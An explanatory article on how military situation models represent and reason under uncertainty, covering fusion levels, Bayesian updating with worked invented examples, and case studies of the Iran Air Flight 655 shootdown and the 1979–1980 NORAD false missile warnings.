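# Representing and reasoning under uncertainty in military situation models

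## What a military situation model contains and where its data fall short

A military situation model is a structured account of the actors, events and relations in a military situation, which people or software build from reports and update as more arrive. A report is one piece of incoming information from a sensor, a person, a document or a program. Headquarters staffs, air-defence crews and ships' operations rooms all keep such a model, whether on a map, in a database or partly in their heads. They use it to decide where to look, whom to warn and what to plan for.

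*Network Fragments* (Laskey and Mahoney, 2013) says that an intelligence analyst building a situation model must work out who the actors are, where they are, what they are doing and what they will probably do next. The analyst draws on radar, imagery, communications traffic and human informants, and interprets this evidence using background knowledge of weather, terrain, equipment and how the opposing force usually operates.

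### The parts of the model

The basic element is the entity, which is anything the model keeps a record of, such as an aircraft, a ship or a unit. Each entity's attributes are its type, size, position, speed and current activity. Relations connect entities, as when one unit belongs to a larger one or two ships travel together. Events, such as a departure from port, have a time and a place. The model also holds expected developments, such as where a column of vehicles will be by dusk.

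*Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks* (2013) gives a small example that combines what a source reported, what an analyst believes and what the model must infer. According to a report, unit A, an artillery battalion, is at location X at time t1 and is moving. The analyst also believes that a second unit, B, is operating in the same area. No report covers what unit A is doing at another time, t2, or how well a location Y would suit unit B, so the model must infer both.

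Entities also nest inside one another. *Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (Laskey, Mahoney and Wright, 2013) uses a simplified army in which a company has two or three manoeuvre platoons and a headquarters platoon, and a manoeuvre platoon usually has four vehicles. The sensors detect tanks, personnel carriers and trucks, but the commander wants to know about companies. Inferring companies from vehicles takes more than counting, because vehicles from the headquarters platoon routinely visit the other platoons.

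Sensors supply relations less directly than any other part of the model. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006) borrows a very broad definition of a situation, "any structured part of reality", and points out that a complete list of individual facts can still leave out the structure. For example, knowing that someone is healthy, wealthy and wise does not tell you whom that person married. An analyst has to infer most relations from what the entities are like and what they do. Two parties who communicate, for instance, may be cooperating. A relation can also suggest an entity nobody has yet seen. A certain kind of radar normally works with missile launchers, so finding the radar is a reason to think the launchers are nearby.

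Steinberg writes each item of information as a list: a relation, the entities it connects, a location, a time and a probability. The probability replaces a plain "true" or "false". One item can contain another, so the model can record that an opposing commander believes something, whether or not it is true.

### Levels of fusion and levels of awareness

Fusion means combining reports from several sources into one account. Its most widely used vocabulary comes from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body whose data fusion subgroup drew up a model of the process in the late 1980s. Several of the model's developers recount its history in *Evolution of the JDL Model* (2023), by Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues. In the version that followed a revision in the late 1990s, the levels run from 0 to 4, and one ship can illustrate them all:

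- **Level 0** concerns signals and features: picking the ship's radar pulses out of the background.
- **Level 1** concerns individual entities: this is a frigate, at this position, on this heading.
- **Level 2** concerns relations and situations: the frigate is escorting two supply ships.
- **Level 3** concerns outcomes: the group will reach the strait by morning.
- **Level 4** concerns the fusion system itself: whether its sensors are properly aligned and how well its estimates are holding up.

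Although the levels are numbered, the original design let engineers choose the order of processing. The same entity can also be represented at more than one level. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues note that one aircraft can be an individual at Level 1, a set of related components at Level 2 and an unfolding process at Level 3. They are frank about the model's authority ("We made it up") and concede that Level 4 fits awkwardly, because it differs from the others mainly in whose properties the system estimates.

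The preprint *Reclassifying Fusion* counts at least ten naming conventions for fusion levels in concurrent use, so "Level 2" can mean situation assessment in one scheme and the fusion of features or of decisions in another. Anyone comparing two fusion systems by level number needs to check which scheme each designer followed.

A separate set of levels, from the engineer Mica Endsley, describes a person's situation awareness: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting how they will develop. A radar operator reaches the first level by noticing three aircraft, the second by recognising them as a formation, and the third by anticipating where the formation will go. The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998) adopts this definition partly because military usage had been much narrower, often covering only the positions of friendly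 and enemy troops. It also distinguishes awareness, a state of knowledge, from assessment, the process of reaching it.

Endsley's three levels resemble JDL Levels 1 to 3, but they classify a person's understanding, whereas the JDL levels classify estimation tasks that a person or a machine may carry out. In practice, the two schemes are linked by how work is divided between machines and people. According to slides by Laskey, traditional fusion systems concentrate on physical properties and leave most work at Level 2 and above to people.

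### How the data fall short

Reports can fail in several ways, which are worth distinguishing because the remedy for one may not help with another. The examples in this table are invented.

| Defect | Military example | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A radar places a ship 400 metres from its true position | A cuff gives too high a blood pressure |
| Missed detection | A lookout overlooks a small boat among the waves | A scan fails to show an early tumour |
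| False alarm | A flock of birds appears on radar as a slow aircraft | A healthy person tests positive |
| Unclear origin | Two radio intercepts may come from one unit or from two | A laboratory mixes up two patients' samples |
| Delay | News of a convoy arrives three hours after the sighting | A bacterial culture takes two days to grow |
| Patchy coverage | Cloud hides a road from a satellite camera | Bowel gas hides an organ from ultrasound |
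| Deception | A dummy tank stands in a field for aircraft to photograph | A patient conceals heavy drinking |

Measurement error consists of noise, which scatters readings around the true value, and bias, which shifts them all in the same direction. Averaging many readings reduces the noise but not the bias. Engineers can measure both by pointing a sensor at objects whose positions they already know. Missed detection and patchy coverage also need separate treatment, though both leave a blank on the map. If a working sensor had a clear view of a road and registered nothing, that is some evidence that the road is empty, but a blank caused by cloud cover is not.

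These defects compound one another, as an example from Laskey and Mahoney shows. An analyst receives a report of a radar emission typical of one type of air-defence battery. The report includes an error ellipse, a region on the map within which the radar may lie. An earlier image shows a unit of unknown type inside the ellipse. An intercept from several hours earlier recorded the same type of radar, but its ellipse barely overlaps the new one. The new report may concern the unit in the image, the battery from the old intercept if it has moved, or a further battery that nobody had observed before. Position error, delay and unclear origin all affect the choice between these explanations, and the number of batteries in the area depends on which is correct.

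The map data underlying the reports can also be wrong. *Envisioning uncertainty in geospatial information* (Laskey, Wright and da Costa, 2010) lists wrong positions, misclassified features, gaps and out-of-date entries among the faults of geographic data. These faults carry over into the model's estimates. For example, if the database gives the wrong soil type for a valley, an estimate of how fast vehicles can cross it will also be wrong.

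Most of these data problems also occur without an enemy. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* sorts hospital mistakes by Endsley's levels, and its headings under perception include data that were unavailable and data that were hard to detect, for instance because something blocked the view. Medicine has a large advantage, however, because a standard diagnostic model, as Laskey, Mahoney and Wright explain, takes the patient as given and covers a fixed list of attributes: background, symptoms, diseases and test results. A military analyst may not know how many units are in a valley and cannot say in advance which attributes will matter for each. Even without an opponent, a civilian radar operator can face the same difficulty when two aircraft cross paths.

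Deception differs from the other defects because an opponent can deliberately alter what sensors observe. In medicine, a patient may lie, but a tumour does not change its appearance to mislead the doctor. An opponent can also worsen the other defects: camouflage produces missed detections, jamming adds noise and false alarms, and radio silence reduces what listeners can cover. Not everything that comes from the other side is suspect, however. Steinberg contrasts decoys, deceptive jamming and propaganda with an enemy radar that reveals its identity and position by operating, generally with no attempt to deceive.

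An error rate measured on a training range may not hold against an opponent who has every reason to change it, whereas a hospital can measure how often a test fails on past patients and reasonably expect a similar rate next year. Where nobody can calibrate a source, Steinberg proposes estimating its reliability from all the available information together, so that each source's reliability becomes another uncertain quantity in the model.

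### Probability and Bayes' rule

Early programs for situation assessment used rules of the form "if these events occur, the situation is S". The National Research Council found in its review that these programs performed poorly because they reasoned only from events to situations, did not account for uncertainty, and had no memory. Probability theory can address all three problems, mainly through Bayes' rule.

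A hypothesis might be that an unidentified ship is a warship. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before a new report is taken into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of receiving that report if the hypothesis is true. It allows reasoning from the situation to the report, which the early rules did not. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next report, so evidence from earlier reports is carried forward.

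The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the report is under one hypothesis than under the other. Then:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

*Theorem for Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, presents the same rule to intelligence analysts, using R for the revised odds, P for the prior odds and L for the likelihood ratio.

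Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ship in ten in a stretch of sea is a warship and the rest are merchant ships. A receiver reports a naval type of radar on an unidentified ship. It reports this for 80 per cent of warships and, by mistake, for 10 per cent of merchant ships.

Likelihood ratio = 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8

Posterior odds = 1/9 × 8 = 8/9, which is a probability of 8/17, or about 0.47

The report is strong evidence, but the ship is still slightly more likely to be a merchant ship because merchant ships are so much more common there.

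The same arithmetic applies to much larger questions, such as strategic warning, the effort to recognise a major threat before it arrives. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick observes that strategic warning is mainly a matter of weighing the odds of imminent attack against the odds of no attack. He proposes testing Bayes' theorem by replaying past crises, using only the evidence analysts had before the outcome was known.

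Analysts can represent many interdependent uncertain quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their direct dependencies with a probability table for each variable. Laskey, Wright and da Costa show one with two variables, the true soil type at a place and the soil type recorded in the database. An arrow runs from the true type to the recorded type because the real soil influences the entry. The probabilities for the recorded type come from checking entries against the ground. In their illustrative counts, 65 of 75 sites with soil A are labelled A, as are 24 of 141 sites with soil D. The likelihoods are therefore about 0.87 and 0.17, so an entry of "A" is roughly five times as probable on soil A as on soil D.

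### The picture and what lies behind it

That network represents the ground and the record of the ground separately. Military displays often merge them. The common operational picture, the shared view of a situation that several commands work from, began as a paper map under sheets of acetate, which staff marked with grease pencils. Larger headquarters now project a digital version on a big screen. Laskey, Wright and da Costa warn that people tend to trust a high-resolution display, and that its quality hides the uncertainty in the underlying data. For example, traditional displays of how fast vehicles can cross open country show predicted speeds without indicating how good the predictions are.

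*High-Level Fusion*, by Costa, Chang, Laskey and colleagues, traces the problem to how the shared picture is defined. If it is defined as a display of troop locations, terrain and infrastructure, developers concentrate on processing and drawing data and neglect to represent the things that gave rise to the data. The paper proposes basing the picture on a model of those things, including units and their components, civilian populations, relations, events, and past and projected movements. The model would also include the reports themselves and their links to what they describe.

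In the case of the two radar intercepts, a display can draw one symbol or two, but either choice hides the uncertainty about how many batteries there are. A model that represents the battery and the reports separately can keep both explanations and revise their probabilities when a new image comes in. If it also represents the area each sensor covered, it can distinguish a valley that is empty from one that no sensor could observe.

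Costa, Chang and colleagues argue from requirements, and their example, a maritime system called PROGNOS, was still in development when they wrote. Their paper therefore makes a good case for what a display leaves out, but it is weaker evidence that commanders would make better decisions with the fuller model. Arciszewski and de Greef, who work on naval command, reach a similar diagnosis in *A Smarter Common Operational Picture*. They call a shared picture that gives everyone sufficient, accurate and timely information "still an elusive target", and hold that understanding a situation takes additional, more abstract information. Costa, Chang and colleagues also want the picture to include uncertainty and alternative hypotheses about everything in it, which a map with one symbol per unit cannot show.

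## Why one best guess is not enough

When reports support more than one account of a situation, a model can keep only the most likely account or keep several and assign each a probability. Keeping one takes less computation and produces a simpler map, but it loses information in two ways.

### What a single account loses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program builds its picture in three stages. It decides which reports concern the same vehicles, then what kind of unit the vehicles form, then what the unit is doing. Each stage passes only its best answer to the next. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all three answers are right is

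0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51 per cent. The commander still sees one definite picture: one symbol, with one unit type and one activity. If the errors are not independent, the true figure could lie anywhere between 40 and 80 per cent, and the display would look the same.

Keeping the alternatives lets the commander see that the best guess is only 51 per cent likely to be right, and it lets a later report revive an account that had looked unlikely. It does not make any stage more accurate. Suppose the first stage gave a 20 per cent chance that the vehicles belonged to two units rather than one, and a new image then arrives that is eight times as probable if there are two. The odds on two units rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent. If the program had dropped that possibility, its prior would be zero and the image could not raise it.

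Keeping only the best guess also loses weak evidence. Suppose the odds that a unit is preparing to move are 1 to 20, and three independent reports arrive, each four times as probable if the unit is preparing to move as if it is not.

| Reports taken into account | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| One | 4 to 20 | 17% |
| Two | 16 to 20 | 44% |
| Three | 64 to 20 | 76% |

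A watch officer who discards any report that does not, by itself, raise the probability above 50 per cent would discard all three, because each alone raises it to only 17 per cent. The officer's estimate would stay at 5 per cent, when the combined evidence supports 76 per cent. The 76 per cent figure assumes that the reports are independent. If all three repeat one sighting, the right answer is 17 per cent.

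Information can be lost when people pass on conclusions without the evidence. Ben-Bassat (2013), in *Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models*, a paper from the 1980s that went online much later, mentions intelligence officers who report upward only their summarised assessments. If three of them each report "nothing significant", their headquarters has no evidence to combine. Ben-Bassat proposes a procedure for interpreting a battlefield in which analysts keep open any hypothesis that is neither confirmed nor refuted. They also keep findings that fit none of the current hypotheses, because those findings may suggest a better one. They commit to a conclusion at the end, when further information is no longer worth gathering or when events force a decision.

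However, the alternatives multiply quickly. If each of ten reports could have come from either of two units, there are 1,024 ways to assign them. Every practical system must drop some assignments, and methods of data association differ mainly in which ones they drop and when.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. The main record is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the crew's testimony and the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and battle-management system.

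*Vincennes* was already exchanging fire with Iranian small boats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The flight left from Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield, and its route led towards the ship. Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airfield, and US intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. The crew first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy".

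Aircraft identify themselves with a transponder, a radio that answers coded queries. Mode II replies come from military aircraft, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. The airliner sent its assigned Mode III code throughout the flight. But about three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

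The investigators traced this report to how the supervisor's equipment worked. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway, but the device that read transponder replies did not follow the plane automatically and kept reading replies from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have supplied the code. The ship's main computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner, but an operator still labeled its symbol "F-14" on the large screen.

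The label did not change as more evidence came in. The tactical information coordinator, who passed details of the aircraft to the command team, queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply. A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight, partly because this one was late. One officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

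In the last minute the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending. The tapes show that it climbed all the way, from 7,000 feet at 29 nautical miles to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The operators' consoles could display altitude in real time, unlike the large screens, but the officer advising Rogers on air defence did not check his. Drawing on the opinion of navy medical specialists, Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect. He also thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude.

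### The reassigned track number

The reported descent has another explanation. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, numbered it 4131, and the data link between the ships kept that number. The number 4474 was then assigned to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical branch, recounts that when Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the jet.

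The investigation supports part of this. Its timeline shows an operator selecting a track numbered 4474 about two minutes before the shooting. That aircraft was 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so the number had passed to another aircraft. The released text does not record Rogers's question. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, takes it from an interview with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in this explanation. Cox states it as fact. Fogarty's conclusion that no two aircraft had shared a number was about 4131, so it does not settle what happened with 4474.

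Dotterway compared the crew's recollections with the tapes. Twelve people gave 18 recollections of altitude, which mostly match the airliner's altitude until about two minutes before the shooting. After that, many are thousands of feet too low. Two crew members also remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the distant jet's speed and well above the airliner's maximum of 385. This is her best evidence. She then removed the recollections that matched the airliner and found that the rest formed a clear line of descent, which is weaker evidence because she had removed the points that contradicted it.

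Her explanation also fits the timing poorly, because track 4474 dropped out of the ship's system forty seconds after the operator selected it, apparently before the last of the low readings. The investigators had another explanation for one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet, which was that the airliner fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

A mistaken report of descent could have influenced Rogers's final decision to fire. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute objects that he had announced his intention to fire before 4474 reappeared. That is true of his first decision, to fire at 20 miles, but he held fire at that range.

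Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, presents the two explanations without choosing between them. According to Rogers, the medical team itself thought it highly implausible that five or more experienced people would misread their displays in the same way. That argument assumes those people reached their views separately, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had. Roberts also describes how the stress explanation gained authority. It began as Fogarty's interpretation of a discrepancy he could not resolve. Psychologists who had read his report then told Congress that stress had clearly contributed, and Congress funded research on decisions under stress.

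### What a better model could have changed

Commander David Carlson, captain of *Sides*, judged the aircraft a "non-threat" because it was climbing, it was slow, it gave off no radar signals, and he knew of no precedent for an F-14 attacking ships. (Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner, but that claim appears in neither the investigation nor Carlson's own account.) Some of his crew recognised it as a pilgrim flight from its transponder code. They told the investigators they had reported this, but the officer concerned did not remember hearing it.

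When Rogers announced that he would fire, Carlson went over his own reasons for doubt again. He concluded that the cruiser's crew, with their better equipment, must know something he did not, and he did not pass them on. He later told the U.S. Naval Institute that he accepted some of the responsibility.

His reasoning made sense for someone who could see only the label. *Sides* received "F-14" without the single momentary reading it was based on. If the label had come with that reading and a probability, Carlson's crew could have compared it with the civilian code on their own equipment. Aboard *Vincennes*, a model that stored the Mode II signal separately from the aircraft could have kept open whether the code came from the approaching aircraft or from something still on the ground. The failure to get a second Mode II reply would then have been evidence for a source on the ground.

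Crowe, in his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation, argued that better information would probably have changed nothing. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". A civilian code or a position in a civilian airway proved little, because an attacker could transmit the code and might choose to fly in the airway. In his view, even a correct altitude would probably not have been decisive. General George Crist, who also endorsed the investigation, disagreed about the altitude and thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

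Each of Crowe's points is reasonable, but considering them one at a time risks repeating the watch officer's mistake. A civilian code, a position inside the airway and a steady climb might together have been strong evidence of an airliner, even if none was decisive alone. But simply multiplying their likelihood ratios would be wrong, because an attacker posing as an airliner would produce all three at once. Their combined weight depends on how often Iranian pilots posed as airliners, and the investigators found that military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes. It also depends on the base rate, and Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled that day.

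A better model might have made someone question the label, but no way of representing uncertainty would have given Rogers more time. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of it dealing with the boats. The U.S. Naval Institute article blames Rogers for the shortage of time, because he had spent half an hour racing towards the fight. A better model would not have helped with altitude either, since the consoles already showed the correct figure. Nor would it have changed how the ship came to be in Iranian waters, which Cox confirms it had entered. The version of the investigation first released left that fact out.

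### The general case for probability

The loss of Flight 655 shows how much harm premature certainty can do, but it does not establish that degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. There are two well-known arguments for that claim.

The first argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, is about bets. Suppose an officer is 60 per cent sure that a ship is a warship and also 60 per cent sure that it is not. The officer should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is a warship, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is not. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay one dollar, so the officer loses 20 cents either way. If both figures were 40 per cent, someone could buy the two tickets from the officer for 80 cents and collect a dollar. Only beliefs that add up to 100 per cent avoid a certain loss. A similar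 argument, using bets that are cancelled unless a particular report arrives, shows that anyone who decides beforehand how to respond to that report must follow Bayes' rule to avoid a certain loss.

The second argument, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, does without money. It assumes that a single number can express how plausible a statement is, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B once A is known. Anyone combining three statements can start with the first two or the last two, and both routes must give the same answer. If F is the function that combines two plausibilities, then

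F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Under some technical conditions, every function that satisfies this equation is ordinary multiplication on an adjusted scale. A similar step for "not A" gives the rule that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. Bayes' rule follows because "A and B" means the same as "B and A".

Both arguments assume a good deal. The first requires the officer to buy and sell each ticket at the same price. Someone with little information might pay at most 30 cents for a ticket and sell it for at least 70, and nobody could exploit that caution. Cox assumes a single number, which rules out such a range, whereas belief functions and credal sets allow it. His theorem also depends on technical conditions, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern later constructed a small, finite counterexample to the theorem as Cox had stated it.

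Consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong. A crew that gave 99 per cent to "F-14" and 1 per cent to "airliner" would satisfy every rule of probability. The arguments constrain how beliefs fit together and how they should change, but the starting probabilities have to come from evidence.

### Rules with grades of certainty

Some rule-based programs of the 1980s handled uncertainty without full probabilities. *Using T-norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application* (Bonissone, 2013), also from that decade, tested one of them, RUM (Reasoning with Uncertainty Module), on a simulated naval problem. RUM had about forty rules for this problem. Under one rule, a vessel that first appears on radar within twenty miles is most likely a submarine. An engineer gave each rule two grades, which could be verbal, such as "most likely". The first grade was for how strongly the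 conclusion follows if the condition holds, and the second was for how strongly a failed condition counts against the conclusion.

For each hypothesis, RUM kept an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end showed how much evidence supported the hypothesis, and an upper end below 1 showed that some evidence opposed it. In the test, a simulated cruiser tracked two vessels and RUM had to classify one of them. It gave "merchant ship" an interval from 0.69 to 1, "submarine" at most 0.2 and "fishing boat" at most 0.02, so it kept alternatives, unlike the single-guess program described earlier. The vessel was a merchant ship, but one correct answer in a small simulation is almost no evidence of how often RUM would be wrong. Bonissone called the experiment "certainly not a complex one".

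RUM's main weakness is that it calculated the certainty of "A and B" from only the certainty of A and the certainty of B. Suppose a ship is equally likely to be a warship or a merchant ship. The probability that it is both is 0. If all warships and no merchant ships are grey, the probability that it is grey and a warship is 0.5. Both inputs are 0.5 in each case, so no formula can give both answers from those inputs alone.

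RUM offered five formulas, and the engineer chose among them. When several rules supported the same conclusion, the choice depended on how much the rules overlapped. Three rules that each give support of 0.17 yield 0.17 if treated as repeating one another, about 0.43 if treated as unrelated and 0.51 if treated as mutually exclusive. These grades are not probabilities, so none can be compared directly with the 76 per cent in the earlier example, which also used a base rate that RUM's rules did not require.

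### The case for simple rules

Despite these faults, rules can be quick and are easy to inspect. When a fact changed, RUM marked the conclusions that depended on it as out of date, and under time pressure it recalculated only those it needed to answer the current question. A user who asked why the vessel was not a fishing boat would find that it was too big, was too far from the fishing grounds and was using radar.

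Rules also need fewer numbers. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable that depends directly on five others needs 32 probabilities, while a RUM rule needs two grades. For rare events, there may not be enough data to estimate all those probabilities. But leaving out a number can amount to assuming one. For example, a rule that ignores base rates treats a common kind of ship and a rare one as equally likely before any evidence comes in.

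The *Vincennes* case gives some support to simple rules. Carlson reached the right judgement in moments from four plain considerations. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. He proposed telling Iran that US ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. A crew could apply that rule in seconds. Flight 655 would have failed it, because its assigned altitude was 14,000 feet, so Fogarty also recommended that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing.

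Designers can combine the two approaches by using probabilities in advance to choose a cue and a cut-off, then giving the crew only the resulting rule. If the decision depends on several weak reports, the cut-off has to apply to their combined weight, or the crew will discard each report for being too weak on its own.

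## Turning a single report into evidence

Bayes' rule uses one new number from each report, its likelihood ratio. To find it, an analyst first lists hypotheses that cover every possibility without overlapping, then estimates how probable the report would be if each were true. The likelihood ratio for two hypotheses is the ratio of these probabilities, and the analyst multiplies the prior odds by it to get the updated odds.

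Zlotnick took part in CIA research on this procedure, in which analysts gave starting odds once and then judged only likelihood ratios. A computer stored the odds and multiplied them by each ratio. For example, if foreign troops moved to a border, an analyst might judge the move twice as likely if war was imminent as if it was not, and enter a ratio of 2. Zlotnick thought that analysts who judged only the evidence would feel less need to defend their earlier conclusions. He also cited findings that people appraise a single item better than a whole body of evidence.

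A vague alternative hypothesis makes the likelihoods hard to judge. "No invasion", for example, covers both ordinary peace and a campaign of threats that stops short of war. Suppose that troops would move to the border with probability 0.9 before an invasion, 0.8 during a campaign of threats and 0.05 in ordinary peace (these numbers are invented). If threats and peace are equally likely given no invasion, the probability of troop movements without an invasion is 0.425, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.1. After months of warnings and propaganda, an analyst might put 95 per cent of the "no invasion" probability on threats, which would lower the ratio to about 1.2.

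Zlotnick thought experienced analysts would be familiar with evidence that looks damning afterwards but was ambiguous when it arrived. A likelihood ratio near 1 is still correct for such evidence. To shift the odds much, the analyst needs a report that distinguishes an invasion from a bluff, such as a report that field hospitals are opening near the border.

Some information influences whether a hypothesis is true instead of resulting from it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba, intending to deter it. An analyst reasoning mechanically might raise the odds of missiles because Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if they were on their way. Zlotnick suggests imagining even odds before the warning and asking what the odds should be after it. With even prior odds, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so the analyst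 can use the answer as the likelihood ratio in the actual calculation.

### Rare contacts and false flags

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 contacts in a stretch of sea is hostile, and that a sensor flags 95 per cent of hostile contacts and 2 per cent of the others. These numbers are invented. Out of 100,000 contacts, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
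| Not hostile | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

A flagged contact is therefore hostile with probability 95 ÷ 2,093, or about 4.5 per cent. In odds form, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1/999 gives posterior odds of about 0.048, which is equivalent to the same probability. The 4.5 per cent is easy to confuse with the sensor's 95 per cent, which is the probability of a flag if the contact is hostile.

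Even a sensor that caught every hostile contact would raise the probability that a flagged contact is hostile only to 4.8 per cent. Cutting the false flags from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 49 per cent. A second, independent flag from the original sensor would raise it to 69 per cent, but a fishing boat that triggered the first flag because of its shape will probably trigger the second as well.

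The flag is still informative, because a flagged contact is about 45 times as likely to be hostile as it was before the flag. An unflagged contact has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hostile. A crew can reasonably use the flag to decide which contacts to examine more closely, but not to conclude that any one of them is hostile.

### False missile warnings

Missile attacks are so rare that even occasional false alarms can outnumber them. On 9 November 1979, the computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, reported a Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the report was false. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*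 explains that a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer, and the system distributed the simulated attack widely through the US nuclear command network.

The tape simulated a large attack, so a detailed and convincing display was about as likely under "training tape" as under "real attack", and its realism was not evidence for either. But the radar sites were detecting no missiles, which was strong evidence against an attack. Tension with the Soviet Union was also low, so officers were sceptical from the start.

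Three more false warnings followed on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, traces all three to one component in NORAD's computer system. The first lasted six seconds, and staff immediately recognised it as an anomaly. The second lasted about 30 minutes, and Time magazine reports that bomber crews started their engines. Programmers then changed the software to catch a repeat of the error, but the updated software did not immediately identify the third.

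Those dates give four false warnings in about 210 days, or roughly a 2 per cent chance of one on any given day. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack on a given day was 1 in 100,000 and that a real attack was certain to produce a warning. After a warning, the odds of an attack would be about 1 to 1,900. If the radars would miss a large attack one time in a hundred and they detected nothing, the odds would fall to about 1 to 190,000. In a severe crisis, with a prior probability of 1 per cent, the warning alone would raise the probability of an attack to about 35 per cent.

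The 2 per cent rate comes from a bad period, and an average over several years might be much lower. Using it also means treating the alarms as unrelated, though a single fault caused three of them. After the first of those three, the chance of another was well above average until engineers found the faulty component. Brown assured Carter that nobody would take an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information alone. That assurance depended on having other sensors and enough time to consult them.

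### What a source can see and how well it is working

A likelihood describes how a source behaves, so the analyst needs a model of the source that includes its pattern of errors as well as its overall accuracy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for any source that names one of several possibilities. The source names the true answer with probability r, its overall accuracy. It names a particular wrong answer with probability (1 − r) multiplied by the share of its errors that name that answer.

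In an invented example, a lookout identifies ships as one of five types and is right 70 per cent of the time. If the errors are spread evenly, a ship of another type has a 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075 chance of being labelled a frigate. A report of a frigate then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.075, or about 9. If the lookout is nervous and always mistakes other types for frigates when wrong about them, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. The ratio is four times as high in the first case, even though the lookout is equally accurate in both.

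Reliability can also change from day to day. Suppose the sensor from the base-rate example has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and that a faulty sensor flags half of all contacts, hostile or not. The probability of a flag becomes 0.905 for hostile contacts and 0.068 for the rest. The ratio of the two falls from 47.5 to about 13, and the probability that a flagged contact is hostile falls from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. A flag also raises the probability of a fault from 10 to 73 per cent, so the crew has more reason to test the sensor than to worry about the contact.

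An analyst's view of the situation also affects which reports from human sources seem believable. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who claimed to have seen objects resembling missiles near Havana. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish also tended to doubt the refugees. In Bayes' rule, the low prior already accounts for a claim's improbability. An analyst who also lowers the likelihood ratio because the claim is improbable counts the prior twice. With prior odds of 1 to 19 and a likelihood ratio of 8, the posterior probability is 30 per cent. Lowering the ratio to 2 because the claim seems implausible reduces the posterior to under 10 per cent.

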